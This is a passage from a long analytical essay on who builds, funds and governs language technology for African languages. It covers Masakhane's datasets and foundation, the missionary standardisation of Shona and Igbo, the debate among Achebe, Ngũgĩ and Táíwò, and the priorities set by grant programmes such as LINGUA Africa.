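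Programs built for English do badly at named entity recognition in African languages, for reasons speakers can readily explain. The ten languages in the study spell "Nigeria" in six ways. Amharic has no capital letters, which are a strong clue to a name in English. Yorùbá, Igbo and Wolof write numbers out in words.

Between two and six speakers of each language marked up sentences from the news. They were unpaid, but all became co-authors on the paper. For half the languages, the text came from foreign public broadcasters such as the BBC and Voice of America, which publish more news in Hausa or Igbo than most local outlets put online. Adelani and colleagues call these sources local, and the stories do cover places and people that matter to readers in Kano or Enugu.

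The annotators agreed almost perfectly, but only after workshops in which they discussed their differences. A follow-up, *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022), extended the work to 20 languages. It measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Among annotators of Nigerian Pidgin, agreement rose from 0.65 to 0.97 after their coordinator went through the disagreements with them.

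By then the work was paid. Each language had a coordinator and three annotators, who received $10 an hour. That was at least five times what Sama's data labellers took home in Nairobi, though the task was much shorter. Each annotator labelled about 200 sentences an hour, so if all three labelled all of the nearly 11,000 Igbo sentences, they earned about $1,600 between them. The money came from the Lacuna Fund, which the Rockefeller Foundation, Google's charitable arm and a Canadian government agency had set up.

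A program flagged words that the annotators had probably marked wrongly, but correcting them was voluntary and unpaid, and the teams for ten of the 20 languages didn't finish. The choice of languages also depended on who was available. None of the volunteers spoke Malagasy or a Khoisan language, for instance, so the project left those out. The researchers also studied which language a model should be trained on before it is used on an African one, a question few others had considered. English was the usual choice, but they found that another African language generally worked better.

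Many of the people involved live abroad. The 2022 paper has 45 authors, of whom 25 gave an institution outside Africa, 12 gave one in Africa, and eight gave only Masakhane. The first author, David Adelani, is Nigerian and was working in Germany and Britain. It is therefore more accurate to describe much of this work as done by Africans than as done in Africa.

Larger collections followed. *AfriSenti* (2023) presents more than 110,000 tweets in 14 languages, which native speakers labelled by the feeling they expressed. The dataset became the basis of an international contest. MasakhaPOS, from the same year, labels nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in 20 languages, with 1,200 to 1,500 sentences in most of them, according to *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026). Members also started a yearly workshop, AfricaNLP, which has met alongside major AI conferences since 2020. Two members, Chris Emezue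 and Bonaventure Dossou, created an online catalogue of work on African languages because such research was hard to find. *Lanfrica* (2020) describes the catalogue, which has since grown into an organisation that was among those supplying speech recordings to Meta.

### A foundation with a payroll

Masakhane has kept growing. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) reports that it has over 3,000 members on Slack. A group that size can vote on the agenda for a weekly call, but it can't sign a contract, employ an accountant or look after recordings for ten years. Small donations wouldn't pay for that work. Masakhane's donations page invites supporters to give $5 or $100 a month and lists three contributors.

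Members therefore set up the Masakhane Research Foundation, a legal body with a board chaired by Kathleen Siminyu, who had run the AI4D language programme. The foundation runs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which has a full-time director, Chenai Chair, and staff for programmes, grants and finance. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of nearly $5 million to the foundation and lists its address in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast.

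The Hub has much bigger plans than the volunteers had. Masakhane says it wants to give a billion Africans useful AI tools by 2029, in health care, education, farming and government services. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* reports that the Hub is trying to collect 500 hours of speech in each of 50 languages, or 25,000 hours in total, far more than Google's WAXAL contains. The Hub is also developing tests in up to 100 languages, as AI4D's *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI* explains.

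These plans favour large languages. Gwadabe and Taban write in *From Data to Impact* that nearly one billion people speak about 50 major African languages, so concentrating on those is the quickest way to reach the target. In 2020 a volunteer who cared about Esan, a small Nigerian language, could build an Esan model. Volunteers can still do that in the community today, or they can apply to the Masakhane African Languages Hub for money. The Hub says it received over 800 applications for its latest round, and it chose 26, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane names 26 grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026).

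The Masakhane African Languages Hub also provides free resources that small groups can use. It has published a guide to building datasets, with template consent forms and licences, and has had it translated into five African languages. It also offers a phone app for collecting speech and text. The app includes keyboards for African languages, and it stores recordings when there is no connection and uploads them later.

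### Groups for one country or one language

Masakhane is the best known of many groups, and its members often belong to others. David Adelani's doctoral thesis, *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), credits the field's recent growth to grassroots organisations across the continent and a few active university laboratories, such as those at Makerere in Uganda and Pretoria in South Africa.

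Some groups concentrate on one language or one country. HausaNLP brings together researchers who work on Hausa. Their survey, *HausaNLP* (2025), covers the datasets and methods available for each task, so that students can see what others have already done. Ghana NLP began as a volunteer project and has released Khaya, an app that translates Ghanaian languages, and parallel corpora for other developers. A narrower focus has practical advantages, because people in one country can meet and know which ministry or radio station might have useful material.

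Others have set up companies. Digital Umuganda, in Rwanda, takes its name from the country's monthly day of communal work. It recruited volunteers to record sentences in Kinyarwanda for Mozilla's Common Voice, a free collection of speech, and later partnered with Google on WAXAL. Lesan, based in Berlin, translates Amharic and Tigrinya. Little text in those languages was online, so its engineers built software to read the Ethiopic script from printed pages.

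Lelapa AI, a Johannesburg company that sells speech recognition and translation to businesses, grew out of Masakhane. Jade Abbott and Vukosi Marivate, two of Masakhane's founders, started it with several others in 2022. *Lelapa AI Adds Voice Generation and Looks Beyond Africa* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the company is adding synthetic speech and preparing to sell its technology on other continents. Another South African start-up, Vambo AI, released a language model called MORENA in October 2026, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026). Its engineers trained the model from scratch on 12 African languages, English and French, and anyone can download it. It has 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

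### Who decides, who works and who pays

African researchers have now tried four ways of organising the work. The table describes a typical example of each.

| Form | Example | Who decides | Who does the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | Masakhane in 2020 | members, who choose their own languages and vote on agendas | volunteers | mostly the volunteers themselves, in unpaid time, with free computing from Google |
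| University group | University of Cape Town | academics, within the terms of their grants | staff and students | the state, the university and some companies |
| Charity | Masakhane African Languages Hub | a board and a director, within what donors will fund | salaried staff, grant holders and paid speakers | mainly foreign foundations and companies |
| Company | Lelapa AI | founders and investors | employees and paid speakers | investors and customers |

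The collective gives its members the most freedom, but they need spare time and a decent internet connection to take part, which suits undergraduates better than market traders or nurses. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021), an outside assessment, describes Masakhane as led by technologists but adds that they also use what they build. Some of the dull work stays undone because nobody has to finish a job.

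Universities can keep people on a problem for years, and they have the best claim to African public money. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) presents a collection of text and a small language model for South African languages. South Africa's National Research Foundation paid part of the cost, the phone company Telkom supported a joint programme with the foundation, and the researchers used the University of Cape Town's computers. But they built the collection entirely from text that was already public, so they did not need to involve any more speakers. Research can have African staff and funding and still involve little participation in the sense Nekoto and colleagues intended.

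A charity can pay speakers properly and run a project for several years, so it is better suited to recording thousands of hours of speech. It also has to satisfy its donors, most of whom are in America. A company can turn a model into a product that a bank or clinic can rely on, and provide support when it breaks. It doesn't depend on donors because its customers pay, but it has good reason to prioritise languages whose speakers can afford its products.

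Some people belong to several of these organisations. Marivate, for example, is a professor at the University of Pretoria and a founder of both Masakhane and Lelapa. This overlap helps ideas and students move between the organisations, and it lets a company's founders understand what volunteers want. It could also create a conflict of interest if a company wanted to sell what volunteers had made for free.

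Google has been involved in almost every part of this history. It lent the processors for the first notebook and gave a grant for larger models. One of its researchers, Julia Kreutzer, was a main author of Joey NMT, and its charitable arm helps to fund the Hub. Masakhane's members choose their own research questions and publish under their own names, but much of their equipment and money has come from abroad. *Power to the People?* (2022) warns that companies with more data and computing power could gain the most from what the volunteers produce. Masakhane publishes its data and code so that other Africans can build on them, but these companies can download the same files.

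## Whether a critique from Aboriginal Australia fits African languages

Masakhane's first volunteers wanted machine translation enough to build it in their spare time, but nobody at Bird's workshops in Arnhem Land said they needed it. The languages are also very different. Kunwinjku, which Bird went to Arnhem Land to record, has about 2,000 speakers. Kiswahili has nearly 50,000 times as many, as well as newspapers, university courses and a place in the parliaments of Kenya and Tanzania. Hausa and Yorùbá also have tens of millions of speakers and a large written literature. Bird's complaints about engineers who call a language "unwritten", or who work as if nobody knew anything about it, don't apply to these three languages.

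Bird had published a study of spelling and identity in Cameroon in 2001, but his 2020 critique divided all the world's languages into two groups. He wrote that perhaps a tenth of them are mainly seen as tools for communication and sources of data. The rest tend to be oral, hard to translate and tied to a place. Hausa would presumably belong in the first group with English, so most of his argument would not concern it. In 2022 he proposed a more useful division.

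### Standardised, local and contact languages

*Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (Bird, 2022) objects to ranking languages by how much data they have, because this makes more data the remedy for every language. Bird cites LORELEI, an American military research programme whose architects promised a tool kit for all 7,000 languages. He also quotes Kuhn, a colleague in Canada, who calls it "ridiculous" to use the term "low-resource" both for Tamil, which has 75 million speakers and an ancient literature, and for Cree, which has 75,000 speakers and few written texts.

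Bird would rather ask what people use a language for. Standardised languages have an agreed spelling, schools that teach it, and mass media. He includes languages well on the way there, such as Zulu and Irish, and is content for engineers to keep building the usual translation and speech tools for them. Local languages are small and mainly spoken, and people use them with neighbours who share their surroundings and way of life. For these languages, as in Arnhem Land, he wants engineers to begin with what speakers already do. Contact languages, the vehicular languages of his earlier advice, include creoles and regional kinds of English. He wants software that handles them as people really speak and spell them.

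Suppose the health ministry in Abuja issues a warning in English about contaminated wells. In Bird's scheme, people who know both English and Nigerian Pidgin pass it on in Pidgin, and others explain it in the languages of their villages. The last step requires no software because the villages already have people who can do it. Villagers reporting an emergency will probably use Pidgin too, and the obstacle is software that can't understand it.

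He also describes messages that would have failed even if translated accurately. During the Covid pandemic, the Australian authorities told Yolŋu people in Arnhem Land to stand apart from each other. Their houses were overcrowded, and elders replied that the government had bypassed them and treated health as a matter for individuals instead of families and clans. "Stay in your family groups" would have made more sense. On the Indonesian island of Flores, villagers who followed the standard tsunami advice to run to higher ground would have risked death in a landslide. This part of the critique applies to any language, no matter how many people speak it. A family of nine living in two rooms in Kano can't keep two metres apart, even if the instruction is translated perfectly into Hausa.

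Bird's reliance on local interpreters is less convincing. One person Meta interviewed described a similar arrangement as a hardship because older people had to depend on younger relatives for health advice. A woman who has just tested positive for HIV may not want her nephew to interpret. Bird also gives no estimate of how many people such interpreters reach. His evidence that communities have little interest in machine translation comes from Arnhem Land and from Kuhn, who found much interest only among the Inuit, so it is not a good guide to interest in Enugu or Mombasa.

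### Four African languages

Bird does not classify any of the languages below. The table applies his scheme to them, with the tools it would seem to recommend.

| Language | Closest category | What doesn't fit | Tools that would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili | contact | it is also an official language with a written standard, and the mother tongue of many people on the coast | the usual tools, and speech recognition that copes with regional varieties |
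| Igbo | standardised | many people speak dialects that differ from the written standard | the usual tools, adapted to several dialects |
| Nigerian Pidgin | contact | some people grow up with it as their first language | speech recognition, and text tools that accept varied spelling |
| Khoekhoegowab | local | it has a standard spelling, school lessons and a radio service | whatever its speakers want, which may include the usual tools |

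Kiswahili belongs in all three categories. A civil servant in Dodoma uses it as the language of the state, a Luo trader in Mombasa uses it to talk to customers, and a family on the island of Lamu speaks the local dialect at home. The categories therefore describe uses better than they describe languages. Bird says he doesn't want to confine a language to one category, and his own examples vary in where they fall. He lists Zulu once among the standardised languages and again as a local language that institutions are developing. He also lists Masakhane's main translation paper under work on local languages, although it covers Yorùbá and Kiswahili.

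Khoekhoegowab, the language of the Nama and Damara in Namibia, is a harder case. It is small, with roughly 200,000 speakers, but people have written it for generations, and Bird regards writing as the key difference between local and standardised languages. The Masakhane member who collected songs and prayers from Damara speakers was working on this language. He began with conversations about things they valued, as Bird recommends, but used the results for machine translation, which Bird would not have expected a small community to want.

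Bird's advice to start with vehicular languages is especially useful in Africa, where a good Hausa or Kiswahili tool can serve people from hundreds of communities. But he doesn't discuss the drawback for smaller languages. In Tanzania, children who stop speaking their parents' language usually switch to Kiswahili, not English, and an excellent Kiswahili assistant would give them one more reason to switch. Speakers of smaller languages might see Kiswahili as the dominant language that Bird worries about elsewhere.

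### How missionaries and officials settled written Shona

For a large language, outsiders may exert authority more through the written standard than through any current project. In his introduction to the 2005 reprint of Doke's *Report on The Unification of The Shona Dialects*, the Zimbabwean linguist Herbert Chimhundu describes how Shona got its written standard. Before colonial rule, people in most of what is now Zimbabwe spoke related dialects but did not call them all Shona. By 1900, seven churches had opened missions in different regions, and the missionaries at each spelled the local dialect as they heard it.

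The missions had practical reasons to want a single spelling. Printing several Bibles would have been expensive, and the government would pay for schoolbooks only if the missions agreed on one version for each province. They argued about the spelling from 1903 to 1928, then asked the government to find an expert. Clement Doke, a professor in Johannesburg, arrived in January 1929 with money from the Carnegie Corporation and worked with a committee of three missionaries. One represented the Karanga dialect, another Zezuru, and the third both Manyika and Ndau. No church had its headquarters in the Korekore area, so nobody represented Korekore. Doke counted Kalanga as a separate language, partly because its speakers came under a different provincial administration.

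Doke took Zezuru, the dialect around the capital, as the main basis for spelling and grammar. The government accepted his report in 1931, and the mission schools taught the resulting standard. He also recommended official recognition for only two African languages, Shona and Ndebele. Chimhundu wrote in 2005 that governments had basically ignored the country's 14 other languages ever since. The 2013 constitution recognises many more languages, including Kalanga. It also lists Ndau as a separate language, though Doke had treated it as a dialect of Shona.

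Britain's East African territories standardised Kiswahili at about the same time, choosing the dialect of Zanzibar over that of Mombasa. These decisions had benefits. Chimhundu credits Doke's spelling with making Shona's novels, dictionaries and grammars possible, and the University of Pennsylvania's *African Languages at Penn* describes Shona's dialects as mutually intelligible. Doke's spelling also left room for some differences in pronunciation. Shona speakers pronounce the verbs "to fear" and "to eat" in many ways, so he chose the neutral forms *kutya* and *kudya*, which people still read aloud in their own pronunciation. He also let Karanga speakers write *uxwa* for "grass" and Manyika speakers write *khamba* for "leopard", but a committee dropped those spellings in 1955, and everyone is now supposed to write *uswa* and *kamba*.

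A program that translates written Shona may lose little from this, since Karanga children learn *uswa* at school. Speech is more difficult. If most of the training recordings come from Harare, a speech recogniser may fail to match a Karanga speaker's pronunciation with the standard spelling. A synthetic voice has to pronounce *kudya* one way or another, however neutral the spelling is. Engineers who test the system on more recordings from Harare won't notice either problem. These are predictions based on how such tools learn, and they could easily be checked by recording each speaker's dialect and reporting error rates for each dialect.

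### Achebe's quarrel with Standard Igbo

In *Tomorrow is Uncertain*, a lecture he wrote in Igbo, the Nigerian novelist Chinua Achebe (1999) argued that a standard can also harm a language. He traced the harm to T. J. Dennis, an English missionary who wanted one Bible for all Igbo speakers. Dennis brought together people from several towns, took words from their dialects, and in 1913 produced a Bible in "Union Igbo", which nobody spoke. When the mission asked its staff for their views in 1918, all the white members replied, but only the three youngest of the Igbo clergy did. The mission's secretary reported that the others were afraid to put their opinions in writing. In 1919, students at a teachers' college voted 19 to 15 for the new Bible.

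Achebe preferred Samuel Ajayi Crowther's approach to the Yorùbá Bible. Crowther chose the living dialect of Oyo, so anyone unsure of a word could go there and ask. Achebe thought the later Central Igbo and Standard Igbo repeated Dennis's mistake, and complained that a child who writes *fa*, meaning "they", has to cross it out and write *ha*. He didn't discuss software, but a spelling checker that accepts only Standard Igbo would make the same correction whenever an adult typed *fa* in a message.

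Many Igbo scholars disagree with Achebe. In *Translator's Introduction*, Pritchett (2003) notes that most trained Igbo linguists see the need for a standard, and suspects that Achebe's justified anger at the missionaries clouded his judgement. In *The historical emergence of 'Union Igbo Bible'*, Igwe and Obiakor even credit the Anglican mission with the language's development. The dialects are also close enough that most speakers can understand one another.

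Ugorji (2005), in *Dialect Communities and Language Vitality*, takes the complaints more seriously. He tells of a man from west of the Niger who had to learn Standard Igbo for an examination and found it almost like learning another language. But he thinks Achebe's alternative, in which all authors write in their own dialect until one dialect prevails, would lead to "linguistic anarchy". It might not even let people write as they speak. A poet from Mbaise can't make a pun on the words for "breast" and "madness", because the official alphabet has no way to show the difference between them. Ugorji proposes adding the missing letters, teaching small children in the local dialect, and introducing the standard later.

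Software could follow the same plan by accepting *fa* and changing it to *ha* only for users who ask. Developers would then need text in each dialect, which would further divide an already small corpus. The Igbo evaluator in Masakhane's early Covid test had already faced this problem and had to choose one dialect before correcting anything. Igbo people, not only foreigners, can make the mistake of treating dialect forms as errors. The teachers who correct *fa* are Igbo, and an Igbo engineer in a hurry would probably train the model on whatever text was available, most of it in standard Igbo.

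### Ngũgĩ, Achebe and Táíwò

Achebe wrote his novels in English, and his reasons are part of a long African debate about language. In 1962 he attended a conference in Kampala for Africans who wrote in English. Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, then a student, went hoping Achebe would read the typescript of his novel. Shaaban Robert, the leading Swahili poet, did not qualify because he didn't write in English.

Achebe (1965) defended writing in English in *English and the African Writer*. He recalled visiting Shaaban Robert, who gave him two books of poems in a language he couldn't read. When the Kenyan poet Joseph Kariuki visited Achebe, each had already read the other's work in English. Achebe argued that colonial rule had brought hundreds of communities together in Nigeria and given them a common language. He had no time to learn half a dozen more languages, and he expected Nigeria's other languages to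 become "tributaries" of the national literature in English. But he wanted a new English that could carry African experience. He gave the example of a priest in his novel *Arrow of God* who compares the world to a dancing mask that nobody can see well while standing in one place. Achebe then rewrote the speech in flat modern English, replacing the mask with a remark about moving with the times, to show how much the speech lost.

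Achebe's argument suggests that software should process Nigerian English accurately without changing it, which is also what Bird recommends for regional kinds of English. A writing assistant trained mainly on American English might well offer the flat version as an improvement on the priest's speech. Good translation, however, would weaken another part of Achebe's case. He could have learned something about the man in front of him from even a rough translation of the Swahili poems, and neither writer would have needed to give up his own language.

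Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o came to regard Achebe's position as surrender. In *Decolonising the Mind* (1986), he argues that colonial armies conquered Africans physically and colonial schools then completed the conquest by making them despise their own languages. He asks why African writers should take proverbs from those languages to enrich English when they could bring Tolstoy, Einstein and Aristotle into Ijaw or Gikuyu. He also says farewell to English and promises to write in Gikuyu and Kiswahili. A shorter essay with the same title adds the political argument that radical writers had been denouncing their rulers in a language that shut out peasants and workers, who could read the Christian Bible in their own languages.

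Ngũgĩ's view implies that translation *into* African languages, the direction in which the systems perform worst, matters most. It also implies that people need keyboards, dictionaries and spelling checkers to help them write new work. He might still have distrusted a Gikuyu translator from Google, since he held that multinational companies keep imperialism going. With the Bible, missionaries had used an African language very effectively for their own purposes, and a company could do the same with advertisements.

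In *English is an African language*, Jeyifo (2021) argues against Ngũgĩ that Africans have made English their own. If so, a speech recogniser that fails on Nigerian English is failing on an African language, though surveys of African language technology rarely count Nigerian English as one.

Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò (2022), in *Against Decolonisation*, objects to much of the talk about decolonisation, but agrees with Ngũgĩ about language. When he was at school in Ibadan, pupils from Cotonou, in what is now Benin, visited for a week. The two groups practised their French and English on each other, and discovered only on the last evening that nearly all of them spoke Yorùbá. He still rejects calls for former colonies to give up anything with a trace of the colonial past. He accepts the word "decolonisation" for winning self-government, but thinks that applying it to culture and ideas denies that Africans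 can take something foreign and make it theirs. His example is King Sunny Ade, whose jùjú music combines Yorùbá traditions with electric and Hawaiian guitars. Táíwò says that anyone who blames colonialism for something today should show exactly how it was responsible and why other explanations are worse.

Táíwò's standard is a useful test for the critics of language technology. By that standard, the missionary origins of Standard Igbo don't condemn it, because Igbo teachers and writers have used it for their own ends for decades. A Yorùbá start-up that adapts an American model could likewise resemble Sunny Ade picking up a guitar. But the owner of an online model can withdraw access while the start-up still depends on it, whereas a guitar maker can't take back a guitar. A start-up that downloads the model and runs it on its own machines has control closer to that of a guitar's owner.

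One of Táíwò's angry critics, a columnist in Zimbabwe's The Sunday News, called his book painful to read and compared him to a victim who becomes a spokesman for the oppressor. This doesn't provide the evidence he demands. The better answer is to supply it case by case, as Chimhundu does when he shows that Korekore was left out of written Shona because of where mission stations were located.

### Saying no

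If Africans are free to adopt a foreign tool, they must also be free to reject it. Bird goes further and accepts that Indigenous people may choose to abandon their languages. People in Arnhem Land have some power to refuse. Bird's research there required approval from the traditional owners and the ranger organisation's board, a permit from the regional land council, and a university ethics review, and any of these could have stopped it.

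Nobody can refuse language technology on behalf of all Hausa speakers, who live in several countries and have no common council. A trader in Kano can decline to record her voice or ignore the finished app, but she can't stop a company from using Hausa text on the web. She also has no obvious right to deny the app to a blind neighbour who wants it. For big languages, the freedom to refuse therefore has to belong mostly to individuals. That freedom would mean little if a bank closed its counter and customers could reach their accounts only through a Hausa voice assistant. Smaller groups can act together more easily. Namibia legally recognises traditional authorities among the Nama and Damara, and one of them could turn away a recording team, though speakers in Windhoek might still take part.

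A language can also lack tools even though its speakers never refused them. Kalanga speakers did not ask the government to leave their language out of Doke's scheme, so an engineer who skips Kalanga today can't claim to be respecting their wishes. People may also reject one form of a technology and want another. Achebe rejected Standard Igbo but submitted his 1999 lecture in his own Igbo dialect, and the organisers printed it in both that dialect and Standard Igbo.

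## Who sets the goals of African language projects

T. J. Dennis needed Igbo speakers from several towns to supply words for his Union Igbo Bible, but he had already decided that they should all share one Bible. Similarly, speakers in a language project today may record thousands of sentences without having any say in what the recordings are for, even if the people in charge call the work participatory.

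### Degrees of participation

How far people participate in a project depends on what they can still change when they join. The table sets out four degrees.

| Degree | What speakers do | What others have already settled | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying data | record, label or correct material | the problem, the method and the use | people describing pictures for Google's WAXAL |
| Consultation | answer questions about their needs or a design | who decides, and whether to act on the answers | Meta's interviews with speakers of Igbo, Tigrinya and other languages |
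| Proposing within limits | choose a language and design a project | the kinds of project, the money and the conditions | applicants for most grants |
| Joint choice of the problem | decide with others what to build, or whether to build anything | nothing that participants can't reopen | Masakhane in 2020, for the most part |

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people mainly to make its plans look legitimate. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Work includes help that people don't know they are giving, such as classifying photographs to prove that they are human. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out, and pay those who take part. Consultation is brief, and the organisers keep control of the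 agenda. For example, when a city requires a public workshop before it approves a building project, the experts may hold one and ignore what they hear. Participation as justice is a long partnership that benefits both sides, and Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company can manage it.

Their reason is that technology companies depend on growth. Investors expect a company's income to rise faster than its costs, so a product has to spread to new places without much extra work in each. A partnership with speakers can't spread like that. If a team spends two years with Dholuo speakers in Kisumu learning what they need, it may have to spend just as long on the next language. Sloane and colleagues were writing mainly about companies, but a charity that promises useful tools to a billion people by 2029 has the same problem. In their short paper, they argue from examples and don't measure whether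 more participation produces better or fairer tools.

Abeba Birhane, the critic of "algorithmic colonization", later wrote *Power to the People?* with six researchers at Google and DeepMind. They don't count people whose posts end up in a training corpus as participants, because people can't take part in something they don't know about. They also point out that participation has a colonial history. In the 1920s Britain governed much of tropical Africa through local chiefs, whose involvement made its orders look legitimate. The paper lists 17 questions for anyone planning a project, including whether participants can question whether the product should exist, what they will own, and whether they can refuse without harm to themselves or their community.

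Masakhane's early translation work is one of the paper's three case studies. Birhane and her co-authors credit the project with trying to give members real influence, including ways to voice objections. But they fear that companies using the volunteers' open data will become "the legitimate arbiters of African languages". Most of these researchers worked for such a company, so the concern comes partly from within the industry.

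Even at Masakhane, the founders had already chosen translation as the task, and they gave newcomers a notebook that came with a corpus and a training method. Members picked the language and could vote to move the community on to other subjects.

### LINGUA Africa

Many groups now have to apply for a grant instead. In 2026 Microsoft, the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm and the Masakhane African Languages Hub launched the LINGUA Africa programme. The Hub is the salaried body that grew out of the volunteer community. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* invited universities, charities, start-ups and others to apply by 15 June. Foreign organisations could apply if they had African partners.

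The programme offered up to $50,000 for creating data, $100,000 for building models or tools, and $250,000 for testing a tool in a real setting, such as a clinic. Winners could also receive cloud computing credits from Microsoft or Google, worth up to $400,000 in the largest category. The partners were willing to consider exceptions to these limits.

Before any community applied, the four partners had chosen the kinds of project and roughly how much funding each would receive. They gave priority to agriculture, education, health, financial inclusion and public services. Applicants could choose the language, the particular problem and the method, but the partners expected every winner to release its resources under an open licence. A village that wanted to record its elders only for its own grandchildren could not have met that condition.

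The funding limits encouraged some choices over others. A group could ask for up to $50,000 to record folktales, but up to $250,000 to try out an app in clinics. This may be sensible budgeting, since pilots cost more than recordings, but the higher limit would still appeal to applicants short of money. The Masakhane African Languages Hub says that one of the two forms of support consists only of computing credits. Winners can spend these only with companies that helped design the programme.

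More than 800 applications came from 64 countries, and 85 per cent of the applications were from Africa, according to Brittle Paper (2026). The partners chose 26, or about one in 30. A later version of Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists the winners, and 21 of them (81 per cent) are based in Africa. Kenya has five, Malawi, Sierra Leone and Uganda have two each, and ten other African countries have one each. Of the other five winners, three are in the United States, one is in France and one is in the United Arab Emirates.

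A winner's address is only a rough guide to who is in charge. The five Kenyan winners include the World Health Organization, headquartered in Geneva, and the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, which the Gates and Rockefeller foundations set up in 2006. But Cameroonians living abroad could well be running the France-based project that will record three languages from western Cameroon.

The next table sorts the 26 awards by the subject named in their titles.

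| Subject | Awards | Of these, based in Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 10 | 8 |
| Agriculture | 3 | 2 |
| Law and justice | 2 | 2 |
| Education | 1 | 1 |
| Journalism | 1 | 1 |
| Humanitarian work | 1 | 0 |
| Language resources for no particular sector | 6 | 5 |
| No subject given | 2 | 2 |

One of the ten health projects also covers agriculture, and another also covers education. More than half of the awards thus went to three of the sectors on the partners' list. This doesn't prove that the list influenced anyone, because most of the 800 applicants may have wanted to work on health anyway. The partners could easily publish a comparison of the subjects of the applications and the awards, which would help to show whether the judges favoured health.

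It would be harder to find out how many applicants adjusted their plans to suit the list. One of the winning projects will create health and education resources in three languages, including Tjwao, which has only a few speakers left, mostly elderly people in western Zimbabwe. Perhaps its speakers asked for help with health care, but the same applicants might also have proposed an archive if the partners had prioritized archives. The partners didn't apply the list rigidly, though. They also chose a collection of Tanzanian Sign Language and a HausaNLP project on speech recognition for four Hausa dialects.

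The Hub says it leads the LINGUA Africa initiative. Microsoft presents the four partners as joint founders and thanks the other three for helping with the selection. Neither explains who had the final say.

### The Hub and its funders

Foreign money has long supported this field. Belay and colleagues name the US National Science Foundation, Google, South Africa's National Research Foundation and the Lacuna Fund as the main supporters of research on African languages since 2005. Of these, only the National Research Foundation is African. Some of the foreign money now passes through an African-run organisation, which can help decide who gets it and on what terms.

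In September 2025 the Gates Foundation committed $4,998,785 over 40 months to the Masakhane Research Foundation, which runs the Hub. The grant is for models and tools that will improve "access to digital solutions for 1 Billion people who primarily speak African languages". The Hub has the same target, which favours the 50 or so biggest languages.

The funders had their own priorities before the Hub opened. In February 2025, according to *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* (Cheney, 2025), the Gates Foundation and donors from Germany, Britain and Canada were about to pledge $10 million, and Masakhane was in talks to become their hub. Zameer Brey of the Gates Foundation said the foundation wanted vocabulary for particular uses, such as HIV, reproductive health and small farms, and a corpus that anyone building models could use. His reason was that the developers of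 a South African chatbot about HIV for girls and women had found that the models didn't recognise a common word for a sexually transmitted disease in men.

Masakhane was recruiting the Hub's first staff within weeks. Its *Grants & Operations Manager*, a set of job adverts that closed on 9 March 2025, already lists health care, education and agriculture among the Hub's sectors. The talks had begun by then, so the dates can't show whether the donors persuaded Masakhane, Masakhane persuaded the donors, or they simply agreed. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed had called for priority to health and education in 2022, with no apparent prompting from these donors.

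The adverts give more detail about whom the Hub answers to. Its director reports to the foundation's board and has to keep projects in line with "donor and community expectations". Other staff prepare regular reports for funders and make sure the Hub meets their requirements. Masakhane doesn't mention any vote by the volunteers, though it may consult them in other ways.

The Hub can also fix goals as firmly as a foreign donor. In a call for proposals that closed in January 2026, it sought speech recordings in 18 languages, with a balance of men and women, according to ITWeb Africa's *Masakhane initiative to tackle Africa’s digital language gap*. TechTrendsKE's *Masakhane Hub Issues Call for Proposals to Integrate 50 African Languages* reports that the Hub also used this call to seek combined collections of pictures, text and speech in 40 languages. In an article for AI4D, Chenai Chair, the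 Hub's director, promises that another programme will support four projects and benefit at least 20,000 women, a number the Hub set before it had found the projects. Applicants to an African funder may have no more influence over the aims than applicants to an American one, although the African funder should know the languages better.

In Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*, the Hub argues that partnerships must "move beyond the funder-recipient model". It also says it "influences global funders" to support African technical independence, but gives no example of a condition that a funder dropped at its request. The Hub insists that data must be used only for the purposes people agreed to. Unless speakers agree to all future uses in advance, this is hard to reconcile with LINGUA Africa, whose winners must let others reuse what they make. But Masakhane's volunteers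 published their own data openly from the start, so the open-licence rule may reflect the Hub's wishes as well as its funders'.

Chair is blunter in an interview with the AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group. She says that before the Covid pandemic people laughed her and her colleagues out of rooms for talking about AI in African languages, and that companies are now interested because they see new markets. Her advice is to "follow the money". She would like African companies to contribute more, so that people in Africa build the products as well as collect the data.

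The Hub is more independent than the chiefs through whom Britain governed, because it can turn down a grant and its founders had been doing this work for years before the donors came. But it would struggle to pay its staff if it turned down many grants. So far it seems to have gained a real say in which languages and applicants receive money. There is less evidence that it can change what the money is for, and it may not want to.

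### Ministers and phone companies

Money from African governments would make researchers less dependent on American donors. GSMA (2026), the trade association of the world's mobile phone operators, announced an initiative called ATLAS Umoja AI at a conference in Abuja on 24 July 2026. Its partners are ministries from Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, and four companies: Awarri, Zindi, Pawa AI and Mozisha. They plan to share data and expertise and to attract investment in AI for African languages. None of the founding partners is a language academy or other body of speakers.

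The initiative grew out of a project organised around phone companies. Its members in October 2025 included Airtel, MTN, Orange, Vodacom, Lelapa AI and the Hub (GSMA, 2025). Orange is a French company, and Airtel's parent is Indian. GSMA's *The African AI Language Models project* calls the work "African driven and owned". It also says that researchers would study commercial models but the working groups would not discuss them. Members could therefore discuss which languages to include but not who would earn money from the result. The operators have a financial interest in the work because GSMA expects services in local languages to bring more people online, where they would pay for data.

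Nigeria had already taken a first step with its own model, N-ATLAS. We Are Tech Africa's *Nigeria Launches N-ATLAS, an AI Language Model* reports that it handles Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian English. Awarri built it with two government agencies by further training Meta's Llama 3. The government thus began with English and the three indigenous languages it already recognises, and left the country's roughly 500 other languages for later.

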